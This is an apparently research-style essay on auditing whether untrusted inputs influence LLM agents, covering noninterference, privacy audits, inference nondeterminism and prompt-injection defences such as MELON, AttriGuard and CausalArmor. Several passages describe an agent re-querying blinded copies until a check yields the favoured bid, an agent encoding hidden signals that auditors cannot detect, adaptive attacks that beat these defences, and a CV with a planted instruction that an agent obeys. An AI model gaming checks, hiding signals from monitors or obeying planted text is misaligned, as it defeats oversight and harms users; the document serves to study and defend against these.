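The agent may remember that it declined a report, which is evidence about what the report said. Suppose 90% of the vendor's reports forecast a shortage and the rest forecast a surplus, and the agent declines 20% of the shortage reports and 90% of the surplus reports. Out of 100 reports, it declines 18 that forecast a shortage and 9 that forecast a surplus. An agent that knows only that it declined a report should therefore lower its probability that the report forecast a shortage from 90% to 67%. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives a medical example in which an AI system looks for suitable blood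 donors and deletes everything it knows about patients it finds unsuitable. If the system keeps a list of the people it has screened, a name with no record attached reveals that the person was unsuitable, so the system also has to delete the fact that it screened them.

The agent may also choose when to delete the input, or which result to keep. Suppose it has read the report, which forecasts a shortage, and wants a high bid. It asks a blinded copy of itself for a bid, and asks again if the bid is low. Without the report, the copy bids high 30% of the time. The chance of getting a high bid is 1 − 0.7² = 51% with two attempts and 97% with ten. Each call satisfies context removal, yet the final bid depends on the report. The models that accepted their copy's verdict more readily when it suited the user were doing a milder version of this. To prevent it, the program must fix in advance when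 it will ask for a bid, and use the first answer.

### Selling to a buyer that can forget

A buyer can't judge a piece of information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay for it afterwards. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow. Suppose the market report is worth $50 to the buyer and costs $30. A buyer who has read it gains $20 by paying and $50 by walking away. The vendor expects this and doesn't let anyone read it before paying. Buyers who can't tell good reports from bad will then pay only for average quality, so vendors with good reports leave, which lowers the average.

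Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, analyse what changes if the buyer can prove that they have forgotten what they read. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and that the buyer can take in front of witnesses. The buyer pays a third party before reading the information. If the buyer likes it, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer takes the pill and gets a refund. A buyer who takes the refund keeps none of the information, so the buyer pays whenever it is worth more than its price, and the seller can safely show it.

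But the vendor has to believe that a buyer who declines to buy the report will forget it. Let v be the value of the report, p its price, and q the probability that a buyer who declines secretly keeps the information. Buying gives the buyer v − p, and declining gives qv on average, so the buyer pays only if p is at most (1 − q)v. For a report worth $50, a vendor who estimates q at 10% can charge up to $45, and one who estimates it at 50% can charge up to $25.

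In Schlegel and Sun's model, people who take the pill remember taking it, so they can still infer something about what they forgot. One of their examples has four possible states of the world. The first two matter to the buyer, while the difference between the last two matters only to third parties, who might later buy that information from the seller. The buyer learns the state and, if it is the third or fourth, declines to buy and takes the pill. Afterwards the buyer can work out that the state was one of those two, but not which, so the seller can still sell that information to third parties.

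Forgetting can also benefit the one who forgets. In an example that Schlegel and Sun credit to Wei Dai, a shopkeeper sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day will charge more on the second if the customer bought. The customer foresees this and may decline to buy on the first day to get a lower price on the second. The shopkeeper's best strategy is then to charge 30 cents on the first day, and on the second day 60 cents if the customer bought and 30 cents if not. This brings in an average of 45 cents over the two days. A shopkeeper who is known to forget charges 50 cents each day and takes in an average of 50 cents over the two days.

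Rahaman and colleagues tested whether inspection helps buyers choose. Their agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. When the agents could read passages before paying, instead of only the titles, GPT-4 bought the best passage and nothing else about 17 percentage points more often, Llama 2 about 18, and GPT-3.5 only 5. Inspection also led to better answers for the same money, particularly when agents spent more. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may judge passages better. The experiment provides no evidence about forgetting, because the simulated marketplace erased whatever an agent declined.

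In a real market, the vendor would need a reason to believe in the erasure. Schlegel and Sun propose running the agent in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor can also give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program it is running. The vendor then has to trust:

- **The hardware.** Researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring the timing of memory use, among other methods. The attacks that Schlegel and Sun cite date from 2016 to 2018, so they don't show how well current chips would resist.
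- **The program.** The proof identifies the program but does not show that it forgets. A processor could truthfully certify that it is running mem0, which keeps the text of deleted memories. Someone has to read the code and check that it erases derived content too.
- **The exits.** Anything the agent sends out before the erasure, such as a request for a quote, is beyond the reach of the hardware.

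The vendor can't block the purchase decision, so a document that the agent reads but doesn't buy can still influence its output. Rahaman and colleagues' agents compare up to three passages side by side, which helps them avoid paying twice for the same information. But an agent could read an expensive report, use it to find out which of two cheap newsletters is right, buy that newsletter and forget the report. Its bid would then be based only on information it had paid for, but the unpaid report would have helped it choose that information. Having a separate copy of the agent judge each document alone could prevent this, but the agent would then sometimes buy the same forecast twice.

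## What can be checked by proof, by re-running and from records

An auditor who wants to know whether the market report influenced the bid may have one of four kinds of access: the agent's source code, a copy of the agent that the auditor can reset and rerun, a live agent that the auditor can give inputs to but not reset, or only the logs of past runs. Source code can support a proof that covers every possible report. The other three give evidence only about actual runs, and that evidence gets weaker in the order listed.

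### Proofs about the program around the model

Proofs about an agent, such as the one Garby and colleagues checked in Lean, cover the program that assembles the prompts but not the model itself. They can therefore support the claim that a planner never received the report, but not the claim that it received and ignored it.

Auditors can also prove differential privacy from source code, by checking that an algorithm adds enough noise. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) cites many tools for this but points out that companies often keep the code secret. When a company does publish its code, an auditor still has to establish that the company runs it, just as a developer who claims to have deleted training data has to show which procedure it ran.

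### What resetting makes possible

Resetting means returning the system to the same starting state before each run. If the agent is deterministic, resetting lets an auditor produce the two runs that prove a violation of noninterference. These runs have different reports but the same other inputs, and the agent makes a different bid in each.

Proving the absence of interference takes far more work. The auditor would have to try every possible report with every possible set of other inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible reports of 500 tokens. The task is easier if the report can affect the bid only through a narrow channel. If that channel is a yes-or-no answer, two runs cover all reports for any given set of other inputs.

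A model with frozen weights is easy to reset because it keeps no memory between calls, so the auditor only has to send another prompt. The agent's environment is much harder to reset because the public price has changed since the original run and the second supplier has already received a request for a quote.

An auditor can save the environment's replies and play them back when re-running the agent without the report, but this creates two problems. The agent may ask a question it didn't ask the first time, which has no saved reply. And if the agent originally asked for the quote because of the report, playing back the quote puts content derived from the report into a run that was supposed to exclude it. A simulated market avoids both problems, but the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real market.

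### How many runs a random agent needs

When an agent chooses partly at random, one differing pair proves nothing, because two runs with the same report can also differ. The auditor has to compare groups of runs. Tschantz and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the output distribution. With ten runs, it works like this:

1. Choose five of the ten runs at random to receive the report.
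2. Calculate the average bid with the report minus the average bid without it.
3. Repeat the calculation for all 252 ways of dividing the ten bids into two groups of five. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

If the report has no effect, each of the 252 divisions was equally likely to be the real one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/252, or about 0.4%, which occurs when every bid with the report is higher than every bid without it. With three runs per group, the minimum is 1/20, which just reaches the conventional 5% threshold.

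Five runs per group would usually miss a large effect. The purchasing agent bids high 60% of the time with the report and 30% without it, so a typical result might be three high bids against one. The p-value for that result is 66/252, or 26%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two probabilities p₁ and p₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly this many runs in each group:

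7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Chance of a high bid without and with the report | Runs per group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,600 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 |
| 60% and 60.01% | 380 million |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. No finite number of runs can confirm that the difference is exactly zero, so a test that finds no difference should be reported with a confidence interval. If about half the bids are high in each of two groups of 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 percentage points either side of the observed difference.

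The auditor can bound the rate of a rare event, such as a payment to an unapproved account, by counting runs in which it never happens. After 300 runs without one, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, because an event with a 1% chance per run would fail to appear in 300 runs only 4.9% of the time. This bound holds only for situations like those in the test, so it doesn't cover a report worded in a way that none of the 300 runs included.

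An auditor with access to the model's token probabilities may need far fewer samples. If the bid depends on one token, the auditor can get the probability of a high bid with and without the report from two calls, which is enough to distinguish 50% from 51%. The auditor can also calculate the probability of any particular long answer this way, but there are far too many possible answers to compare them all.

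### The limits of privacy audits

Auditing differential privacy is harder than estimating the chance of a high bid, because ε limits the change in probability of every possible output, including the rarest. Gilbert and McMillan considered an auditor who can submit any dataset to a system and collect as many random outputs as needed. They worked out how many outputs the auditor needs to have at least a two-thirds chance of accepting a private system, and at least the same chance of rejecting one that exceeds the claimed limit by more than a set tolerance.

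No finite number of queries is enough to verify pure differential privacy if the auditor knows nothing else about the system. An output might have a probability of one in a trillion with one dataset and zero with its neighbour. The ratio between them is infinite, which violates pure differential privacy, but the auditor will probably never see that output. Even if a trillion queries were feasible, the violation could be in an even rarer output.

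An auditor can verify approximate differential privacy because its slack, δ, lets the auditor disregard very rare outputs. But the number of queries per dataset grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A bid in whole dollars up to $1,000 has 1,000 possible values, while a 20-token message has about 10^100. If the auditor has a full description of the system's output distributions, even an untrusted one, the number of queries grows with the square root of the number of possible outputs instead. Small values of δ also require many queries, about 1/δ² per dataset. For δ = 10^−8, which Gilbert and McMillan regard as typical, that is about 10^16.

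They also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it. If r outputs per dataset are enough for a reliable audit, then r outputs are enough to tell two neighbouring datasets apart in any system the audit must reject. So if an attacker would need a billion outputs to exploit a system's breach of a strict limit, an auditor would need at least a billion to detect it.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result about measuring ε. Without assumptions about the output distributions, no method that only samples outputs can guarantee an estimate of any given accuracy. If the distributions are smooth enough, a simple histogram method works. But smoothness is a questionable assumption for a language model, which might often bid $110 and never $109. A dishonest company could also falsely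 claim that its distributions are smooth, though the paper describes a check that detects some of these false claims.

Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, test one pair of datasets at a time. They collect the same number of outputs from each dataset and sort them. At each cut-off, they compare the two datasets' shares of outputs on either side, and they reject the privacy claim if the shares differ by more than the claim allows plus a margin for chance. With 1,000 outputs per dataset and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, their formula gives a margin of about 7.5 percentage points on each share.

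The limit on false alarms holds for any output distribution, but no such limit is possible for missed violations. Shi and Ma prove that any auditor who wrongly accuses private systems at most 5% of the time must miss some serious violations at least 95% of the time. For example, suppose an agent writes long messages, never repeats one, and uses a secret rule to encode in each whether it had the report. The two sets of possible messages don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, but an auditor who doesn't know the rule sees only two collections of messages with no repeats.

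Detection becomes reliable if the ratio between the two probability densities only rises or only falls as the output increases. A count with Laplace noise meets this condition, so the method could audit a noisy count of shortage forecasts. The method doesn't show whether an agent's prose is private. Passing on one pair of datasets also doesn't establish the guarantee for any other pair.

### When identical requests get different answers

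Language model servers often give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature zero. If they didn't, an auditor would need only one run with the report and one without. The answers differ because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

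Batching is one cause of a changed order. Servers process requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up long sums. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, explain that the arithmetic for a given token depends on the shape of the batch but not on the contents of the other requests. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, first one at a time and then under load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched for all 512. After the first difference, the two versions of most answers soon had little in common.

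Caching is the other cause. An agent sends its whole context again at every step, so servers save their calculations for the opening part, or prefix, and reuse them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, at temperature zero and with one request at a time. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, across ten combinations of model, number format and server software. Turning reuse on changed the agent's course in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the combination. Repeating the run with reuse still on changed the course in 9% to 78% of tasks.

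Most of the variation between repeated runs with one server program came from a second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default. With one model, 31 of 80 tasks changed when this cache was on and one changed when it was off. Restoring the cache to the same state before each request eliminated the differences. The server was therefore deterministic, but its output depended on earlier requests as well as the current one.

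If identical requests can give different bids at temperature zero, a changed bid after the report is removed doesn't show that the report influenced it. The auditor first has to measure how often identical requests give different bids. Removing the report also shortens the prompt, which can change the rounding. Replacing the report with neutral text of the same number of tokens is a cleaner test of whether the report's contents mattered.

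But the same variation can also be a real influence from other inputs. If X is everything that other users send to the server, a bid that changes because the server was busy violates noninterference. In *CORUN*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) design a server that meets a "determinism contract", under which the output must stay the same whatever other requests are running and whenever they arrive. This amounts to noninterference from other users' requests, for an observer who sees the text but not how long it took. The contract assumes that the weights, settings, hardware and software don't change.

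Caching can also weaken context removal. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the report in one call and calculates its bid in a second call that doesn't include it. The first call may have changed what is in the cache, and therefore the rounding in the second. This probably wouldn't pass on the forecast itself in any useful form, but the bid could still differ from what it would have been without the report. Resetting the cache before the second call would prevent this difference.

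Deterministic inference is slower. The usual approach keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size, which rules out many of the hardware's faster methods. Gond and colleagues found that a server handling 11 requests slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second when only one of them needed a deterministic answer. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74%.

Both papers propose faster methods. LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size. If the results differ, it returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction. CORUN processes each prompt alone and pads every later batch to the same size, which made it between 15% and 324% faster than the usual deterministic method.

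An auditor can avoid most of these drawbacks by running a private copy one request at a time, with caching off. But this copy may produce different outputs from the server users rely on, particularly when two tokens are almost equally likely.

### Checks that re-run an agent while it works

Three defences against prompt injection use a form of re-running to check whether untrusted text caused an action the agent is about to take. The check has to finish within seconds, so they use only a few extra model calls, whereas an audit might use thousands of runs.

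At each step, *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time without the user's request. The second run receives everything the tools have returned, including the untrusted text, and a neutral instruction to summarise it and carry out any instructions in it. MELON converts the tool calls from both runs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and stops the agent if a call in the real run closely resembles one in the second run. The reasoning is that an action that appears without the user's request must have come from the untrusted text.

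*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the user's request and rewrites the untrusted text to weaken any commands in it while preserving the facts. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. The model then chooses its next action again, with the same record of earlier actions, so that small differences in planning don't build up. AttriGuard blocks a tool call if no equivalent call appears in this second run. When the details of a call differ, another model judges whether it still fits the user's request.

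*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) examines only actions with serious consequences, such as sending a message. It deletes the user's request and each untrusted passage, one at a time, and measures how much each deletion lowers the log probability of the proposed action. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so CausalArmor calculates them on a smaller model. If deleting a passage lowers the probability more than deleting the user's request does, CausalArmor cleans that passage, blanks out the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and runs the agent again. Blanking out the reasoning removes some of the content derived from the passage. Attacks succeeded 0.29% of the time on average with this step and 1.75% without it.

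The table gives results from each system's own paper. The tests used different attacks and tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| System and model | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON, GPT-4o | 16.1%, 0.2% | 80%, 68% | About twice the model calls |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5%, 0% | 60%, 54% | 2.9 times the running time |
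| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9%, 3.7% | 74%, 71% | 1.4 times the running time |

MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real risks, because in each case the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. The tests of AttriGuard by He and colleagues excluded such tasks. The completion rates are also fairly noisy; with Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard appeared to raise completion from 58% to 67%.

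The low rates of successful attack depend on attackers not adapting to the defence. In tests by He and colleagues, an automated attacker had full knowledge of each defence and up to 200 attempts at each of 61 tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacker beat AttriGuard on 6.6% of the tasks and MELON on 82%. Zhu and colleagues give a mathematical bound on MELON's errors when it uses many neutral instructions, but the bound assumes that the two runs resemble each other more during attacks than at other times. An adaptive attacker can try to violate that assumption.

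Overdetermination causes problems here too. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and an email in the inbox also tells it to pay. The payment appears even without the user's request, so MELON may block it. AttriGuard would probably allow it, since the request is enough without the email. CausalArmor has trouble when two untrusted passages contain the same instruction, because deleting either one alone may have little effect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might therefore spread their influence over several passages.

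None of the three would be likely to detect the market report's effect on the bid. MELON masks the user's request, which leaves the agent no reason to bid, so it finds no matching action. AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the forecast of a shortage because it is a fact and not a command, so the agent still bids high. In CausalArmor, deleting the employer's request to buy aluminium would probably reduce the chance of the bid far more than deleting the report would. These systems check whether untrusted text has taken over the agent's choice of action, which is much narrower than checking whether the text had any influence.

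### A live system that nobody can reset

The vendor might want to know whether a customer's agent uses reports it hasn't paid for. The vendor can send reports and perhaps see some bids, but it can't return the agent to an earlier state, and each report may change the agent's memory. Tschantz and colleagues prove two theorems about this situation that hold even if the system is deterministic and the auditor sees every input and output.

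**Any auditor that can report interference from a series of inputs and outputs can report it falsely.** Suppose the auditor reports interference after seeing one such series. A second system could produce the same outputs in the same order whatever inputs it receives, as a recording does. That system has no interference, but the auditor would see the same series and report interference.

**No analysis of a series of inputs and outputs that can report noninterference is always right when it does so.** If an auditor reports noninterference after seeing some series, another system could produce the same series but would have given a different output if the first protected input had been different. That system has interference, yet the auditor would give it the same verdict. This proof requires at least two possible protected inputs and two possible outputs.

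For example, suppose the vendor reports a shortage and sees a high bid, then reports a surplus and sees a low one. An agent that always bids high first and low second would produce the same record. If the vendor could reset the agent between reports, this agent would bid high both times, so the first proof fails for resettable systems. The second proof still works for them unless the auditor tries every input.

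Random assignment gives the vendor strong evidence, but never certainty. Suppose the vendor deals with ten separate copies of the agent and sends the report to five of them, chosen at random. A recording's bids don't depend on which copies receive the report, so if it produced five high bids and five low ones, the chance that the high bids came from exactly those five copies would be 1 in 252.

The copies might still affect each other, for instance through a shared memory. Tschantz and colleagues found such effects when they used automated web browsers to study Google's advertising. In one experiment, browsers that ran alone received 37 different ads, while those that ran alongside seven others received 25, and three repetitions showed the same pattern. The permutation test remains valid despite such effects, but it requires random assignment. If a vendor ran the copies with the report in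 the morning and those without it in the afternoon, any difference might reflect only a change in the market.

The vendor could also plant a trap in the report. Map publishers sometimes include a false street so that they can recognise copies, and investigators have given each suspect a slightly different version of a secret to find out who leaked it. If the vendor's report contains an invented figure of 4.37% and the agent quotes that figure to a broker, even one run is convincing evidence that the agent used the report. But a trap detects only copying, so it would not show whether the report had raised a bid from $100 to $110.

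### What logs can add

Logs record only what happened. The vendor offers the report when prices are rising, and the logs include no run in which prices were rising and the report was absent. They therefore can't separate the report's effect from the effect of rising prices, and more logs of the same kind won't change that.

A log can still rule out some routes of influence. If it contains the full prompt that produced the bid, an auditor can check whether that prompt included the report or an obvious summary of it. Content derived from the report in less obvious ways is harder to recognise, and the auditor can't prove from the log alone that it is complete or genuine.

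Logs are most useful when they let the auditor set up a new run. If the agent's software saved the exact context from just before the agent opened the report, and the same model is still available, the auditor can restart from that point without the report as many times as needed for the statistics. The log has to include the model version, the sampling settings and the tool results as well as the conversation. To reproduce a particular answer token by token on a server that caches, the auditor also needs the state of the cache. *Same Request, Different Answer* found that deployed systems neither report nor control this state.

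## What happens when exact equality is relaxed

An auditor who can't show that two output distributions are equal may still be able to show that they are close. But a claim of "almost no influence" is hard to interpret without knowing how the auditor measured closeness, which inputs the claim covers and how many steps the agent takes. Depending on these factors, the same agent can look nearly unaffected by the input or completely determined by it.

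### Small differences over many steps

Suppose the market report shifts the purchasing agent's output distribution by a total variation distance of at most 0.01 at each step, as long as everything before that step was the same. The agent takes 200 steps. To find out how far apart complete runs can be, we generate two runs side by side, one with the report and one without:

1. At the first step, the coupling lemma lets us pair the two draws so that they differ with probability at most 0.01.
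2. If they agree, both runs still have the same history apart from the report, so we can pair the next two draws in the same way.
3. If they differ, the guarantee no longer applies, and we assume the worst about the remaining steps.

The two runs agree throughout with probability at least 0.99^200, or about 0.13, so they differ somewhere with probability at most about 0.87. The distance between complete runs has the same upper bound.

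Some agents reach the limit. If the report gives an agent a 1% chance at each of 200 steps of sending a message it would otherwise never send, 87% of runs with the report contain such a message and no runs without it do. For other agents, the distance is far below the limit. Suppose each step is a choice between two options, and the report raises the chance of one of them from 50% to 51%, regardless of earlier choices. Over 200 steps, the agent picks that option about two more times on average, but the count has a standard deviation of about seven with or without the report. The distance between the distributions of complete runs with and without the report is therefore only about 0.11.

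Directly measuring the distance between complete runs avoids multiplying by the length of the run. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) does this for agents trained to imitate an expert, and its proof has no extra factor for length.

Errors can also fade. *Perturbations of Markov Chains* (Rudolf, Smith and Quiroz, 2024) considers a process whose next state depends only on its current one. Suppose each step reduces the expected distance between any two states by at least a fraction α, and a disturbance adds at most e per step. The distance between the disturbed and undisturbed processes after a step is then at most (1 − α) times the previous distance, plus e. If both processes start in the same state, this distance never exceeds e/α. With e = 0.01 and α = 0.2, it is at most 0.05 after any number of steps.

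This limit applies to the state at a given moment, since a record of the whole run would still contain every earlier difference. It could cover an agent that starts each day with an empty context and sees only the current price and yesterday's bid. It doesn't help with an agent that keeps its full history in context, at least if we measure total variation distance, because two histories that differ never become identical again.

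The evidence from language models is mixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which interaction between agents amplified some small changes and dampened others, depending on the model and the change. When a single agent writes software, tiny differences often matter. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved 35% of tasks on an average attempt but about 60% at least once in five attempts. So for at least a quarter of the tasks, the result could change even when the request stayed the same. Two runs of another model first differed at the 94th token, where one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched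 a whole directory and solved the task.

### When the agent always picks the likeliest token

At temperature zero, even a tiny shift in probabilities can change the bid every time. If the chance of a high bid is 50.1% with the report and 49.9% without it, the distance between the two bid distributions is only 0.002 when bids are sampled, but 1 at temperature zero.

A small shift in probabilities can change which option is likeliest only when the top two are nearly tied. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the likeliest token can change only if the total variation distance is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. The original top token can lose at most that distance in probability and the new one can gain at most that distance, so the two changes can close a gap of at most twice the distance. If the agent without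 the report bids low with probability 0.65 and high with probability 0.35, the gap is 0.3, and any shift smaller than 0.15 leaves low as the likelier bid.

Near-ties are common enough to matter over a long answer. Felicio compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of them and found that the share of positions where the most likely token changed was usually close to the average total variation distance. If removing a report had a similar effect, which Felicio did not test, an average distance of 0.01 would change the most likely token at about one position in a hundred. A single change can redirect the rest of the answer. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), rounding differences alone changed 60% of 150 answers within 128 tokens. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes the divergence between slightly disturbed runs as intermittent and jump-like, so two runs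 can look stable for some time before they separate.

### Rare triggers

The report's average effect can be small even when the report almost completely determines the agent's bid on some purchase orders. Suppose the report makes no difference unless the order carries a particular code, which appears on one order in 10,000. On those orders, the agent bids high with the report and low without it, with a one-in-a-million chance of the opposite bid in each case.

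Another agent treats every order alike but sometimes pays an unapproved account, with a probability of one in 10,000 if it has the report and one in ten billion if it doesn't. The table compares the two agents on several measures. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with the report and its probability without it, weighted here by how likely each output is with the report.

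| Measure | Rare order | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance, averaged over orders | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| KL divergence, averaged over orders | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| Total variation distance on the worst order | almost 1 | 0.0001 |
| Largest ratio between two probabilities | 1 million | 1 million |

Neither average detects either problem. Total variation distance detects the rare order only if the auditor looks for the worst order instead of averaging, and it misses the rare payment either way. The largest ratio, which pure differential privacy limits, detects both. Allowing a slack δ of 0.0001 would permit the rare payment but not the rare order.

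Average KL divergence can also rank models wrongly when they are tested on different text. Felicio looked at pairs of altered models tested this way, where one clearly changed more tokens than the other. Average KL divergence gave the better score to the model that changed more tokens in 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for total variation distance.

An average is still the right measure for some purposes. If the report can cost the employer at most $10 a sheet, an average distance of 0.0001 adds at most a tenth of a cent to the average cost per sheet. But this assumes that orders with the code stay rare. The average is irrelevant if a vendor knows the code and can get it onto an order. Testing on ordinary orders is unlikely to reveal the problem, since 300 random orders have only a 3% chance of including the code.

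### Geometric Information Flow

Exact label tracking treats everything in the context as a possible influence on every later token. To find out which passages matter most, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, developed a score called Geometric Information Flow. It approximates mutual information, which is the average number of bits that observing one quantity reveals about another. For the market report, the calculation works like this:

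1. Choose the passage (the report) and an output token (say, the price in the bid). The model represents each token of the passage by an embedding, a long list of numbers.
2. Imagine adding small random noise to those numbers while leaving the rest of the context alone. The noise follows a normal distribution with variance τ.
3. Use the model's derivatives to calculate how each small change would move the probabilities of the next token. A matrix M summarises the result: a change u causes a KL divergence of about ½uᵀMu.
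4. Replace the model with a Gaussian channel, a simple system that multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds normal noise. Choose the matrix so that every change u has the same effect, ½uᵀMu, in the channel.
5. Calculate the channel's mutual information, for which there is an exact formula: ½ log₂ det(I + τM).

The formula equals half the sum of log₂(1 + τλ) over the eigenvalues λ of M, which measure how strongly the output responds in different directions. If the output responds in only one direction and τλ = 3 there, the score is ½ log₂ 4, or 1 bit. If no small change moves the output, every λ is zero, and so is the score.

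Computing M exactly would take thousands of passes through a large model for each output token, so Štorek and colleagues estimate the sum of the eigenvalues from a few random directions. This gives a slightly looser limit of τ/2 times the sum, measured in nats rather than bits. In a test on 150 output tokens, their roughest estimate ranked the input tokens almost as the exact calculation did, with a correlation of 0.96.

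The paper's main example is an agent that screens job applicants. Its instructions require five years of professional experience with Python and machine learning. One applicant has two years of JavaScript and some Python, but the CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The score is 82 bits for the planted instruction, 27 for the agent's real instructions and 16 for the rest of the context.

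The ranking of these figures is more informative than their size, which depends on the choice of τ. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, but the formula can give values that exceed that limit.

Štorek and colleagues tested whether the score separates runs with a security violation from runs without one. The AgentDojo and MSB (MCP Security Bench) benchmarks contain planted instructions, while AgentDAM tests whether web-browsing agents reveal private data. For each run, they calculated what share of the 50 highest-scoring input tokens belonged to the planted instructions or private data. The table gives the probability, averaged over six models, that this share was higher in a run with a violation than in one without. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5.

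| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Information Flow | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Derivatives of the chosen token's score only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention weights | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The simpler method in the second row did almost as well, so most of the advantage over attention weights seems to come from using derivatives rather than from the information theory. The test also relied on the benchmarks' labels for planted and private text, which a monitor would not have in practice.

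Štorek and colleagues used Lean to check a theorem that the true mutual information between the added noise and the next token is at most the score plus an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. The proof assumes that the model responds almost linearly to small enough changes, with an error no larger than a constant times the square of the change. It also assumes that the random estimate is accurate. It does not show that any deployed model meets the first assumption within a useful range, or how large the error in the bound is at a particular noise level.

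### Nudging a report and removing it

Even if small changes to the report have a limited effect, deleting it can have a large one, and the terms of the trial concern deletion. Let x be the strength of the forecast in the agent's context, where 0 means no report and 1 means the actual report. Suppose the chance of a high bid is 1 − e^(−5x), a function that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) uses to show how derivatives can mislead. At x = 1 the slope is 0.034, so reducing x by 0.01 lowers the chance of a high bid by about 0.0003. Removing the report lowers that chance from 0.993 to 0.

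The report's effect is saturated here because the agent is already so convinced of a shortage that a slightly weaker forecast makes no difference. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) warns that language models can behave this way, with derivatives close to zero for tokens that still change the output when modestly altered. Real text makes the problem worse because no other word differs from "shortage" by an arbitrarily small amount, so any actual edit may fall outside the range where the theorem is accurate. The derivative can also overstate the report's influence, if the bid is close to a tie and responds sharply to a small change in the report but would be the same with no report.

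Štorek and colleagues describe an agent that turned a user's private notes into a public comment. The comment included a neighbour's name but not a home address, and the address received a score of zero. They present this score as certifying zero flow, but it shows only that slight changes to the address would have had no first-order effect on the tokens tested. The agent might still have written a different comment if the notes had contained no address.

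### Testing the relaxed definitions

Each of the four definitions has at least one relaxed form, and some have several. We can compare these forms by checking whether a small allowed difference stays small over many steps, whether the form excludes rare triggers, and whether it still holds after further processing of the output.

The requirement for further processing is the easiest to satisfy. As with differential privacy, turning the agent's bid into an email can't increase the total variation distance, provided the program that does this has no other access to the report. The same holds for mutual information, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this rule to a filter that blocks forbidden actions. Picking the most likely token doesn't violate the rule, because it operates on the model's probabilities rather than on a sampled output.

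| Relaxed definition | Many steps | Rare triggers | Further processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, with a small distance at each step | Fails | Excludes rare orders, not rare actions | Passes |
| Noninterference, with a small distance over the whole run | Passes | Excludes rare orders, not rare actions | Passes |
| Differential privacy | Passes, but the bound grows | Passes, apart from the slack δ | Passes |
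| Retrain standard, with similar distributions of weights | Passes | Passes, apart from the slack δ | Passes |
| Retrain standard, with similar predictions on average | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Context removal that is complete in nearly every run | Passes | Excludes rare orders, not rare actions | Passes |
| Context removal that leaves a trace with little effect on the next answer | Fails | Fails | Fails |

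The relaxed forms of noninterference in the table allow only a small total variation distance for every pair of reports and every combination of other inputs, so they also cover a coded order. If the limit applies to each step, the distance can compound over a run. Garby and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole run, so the distance compounds only if someone restarts the program.

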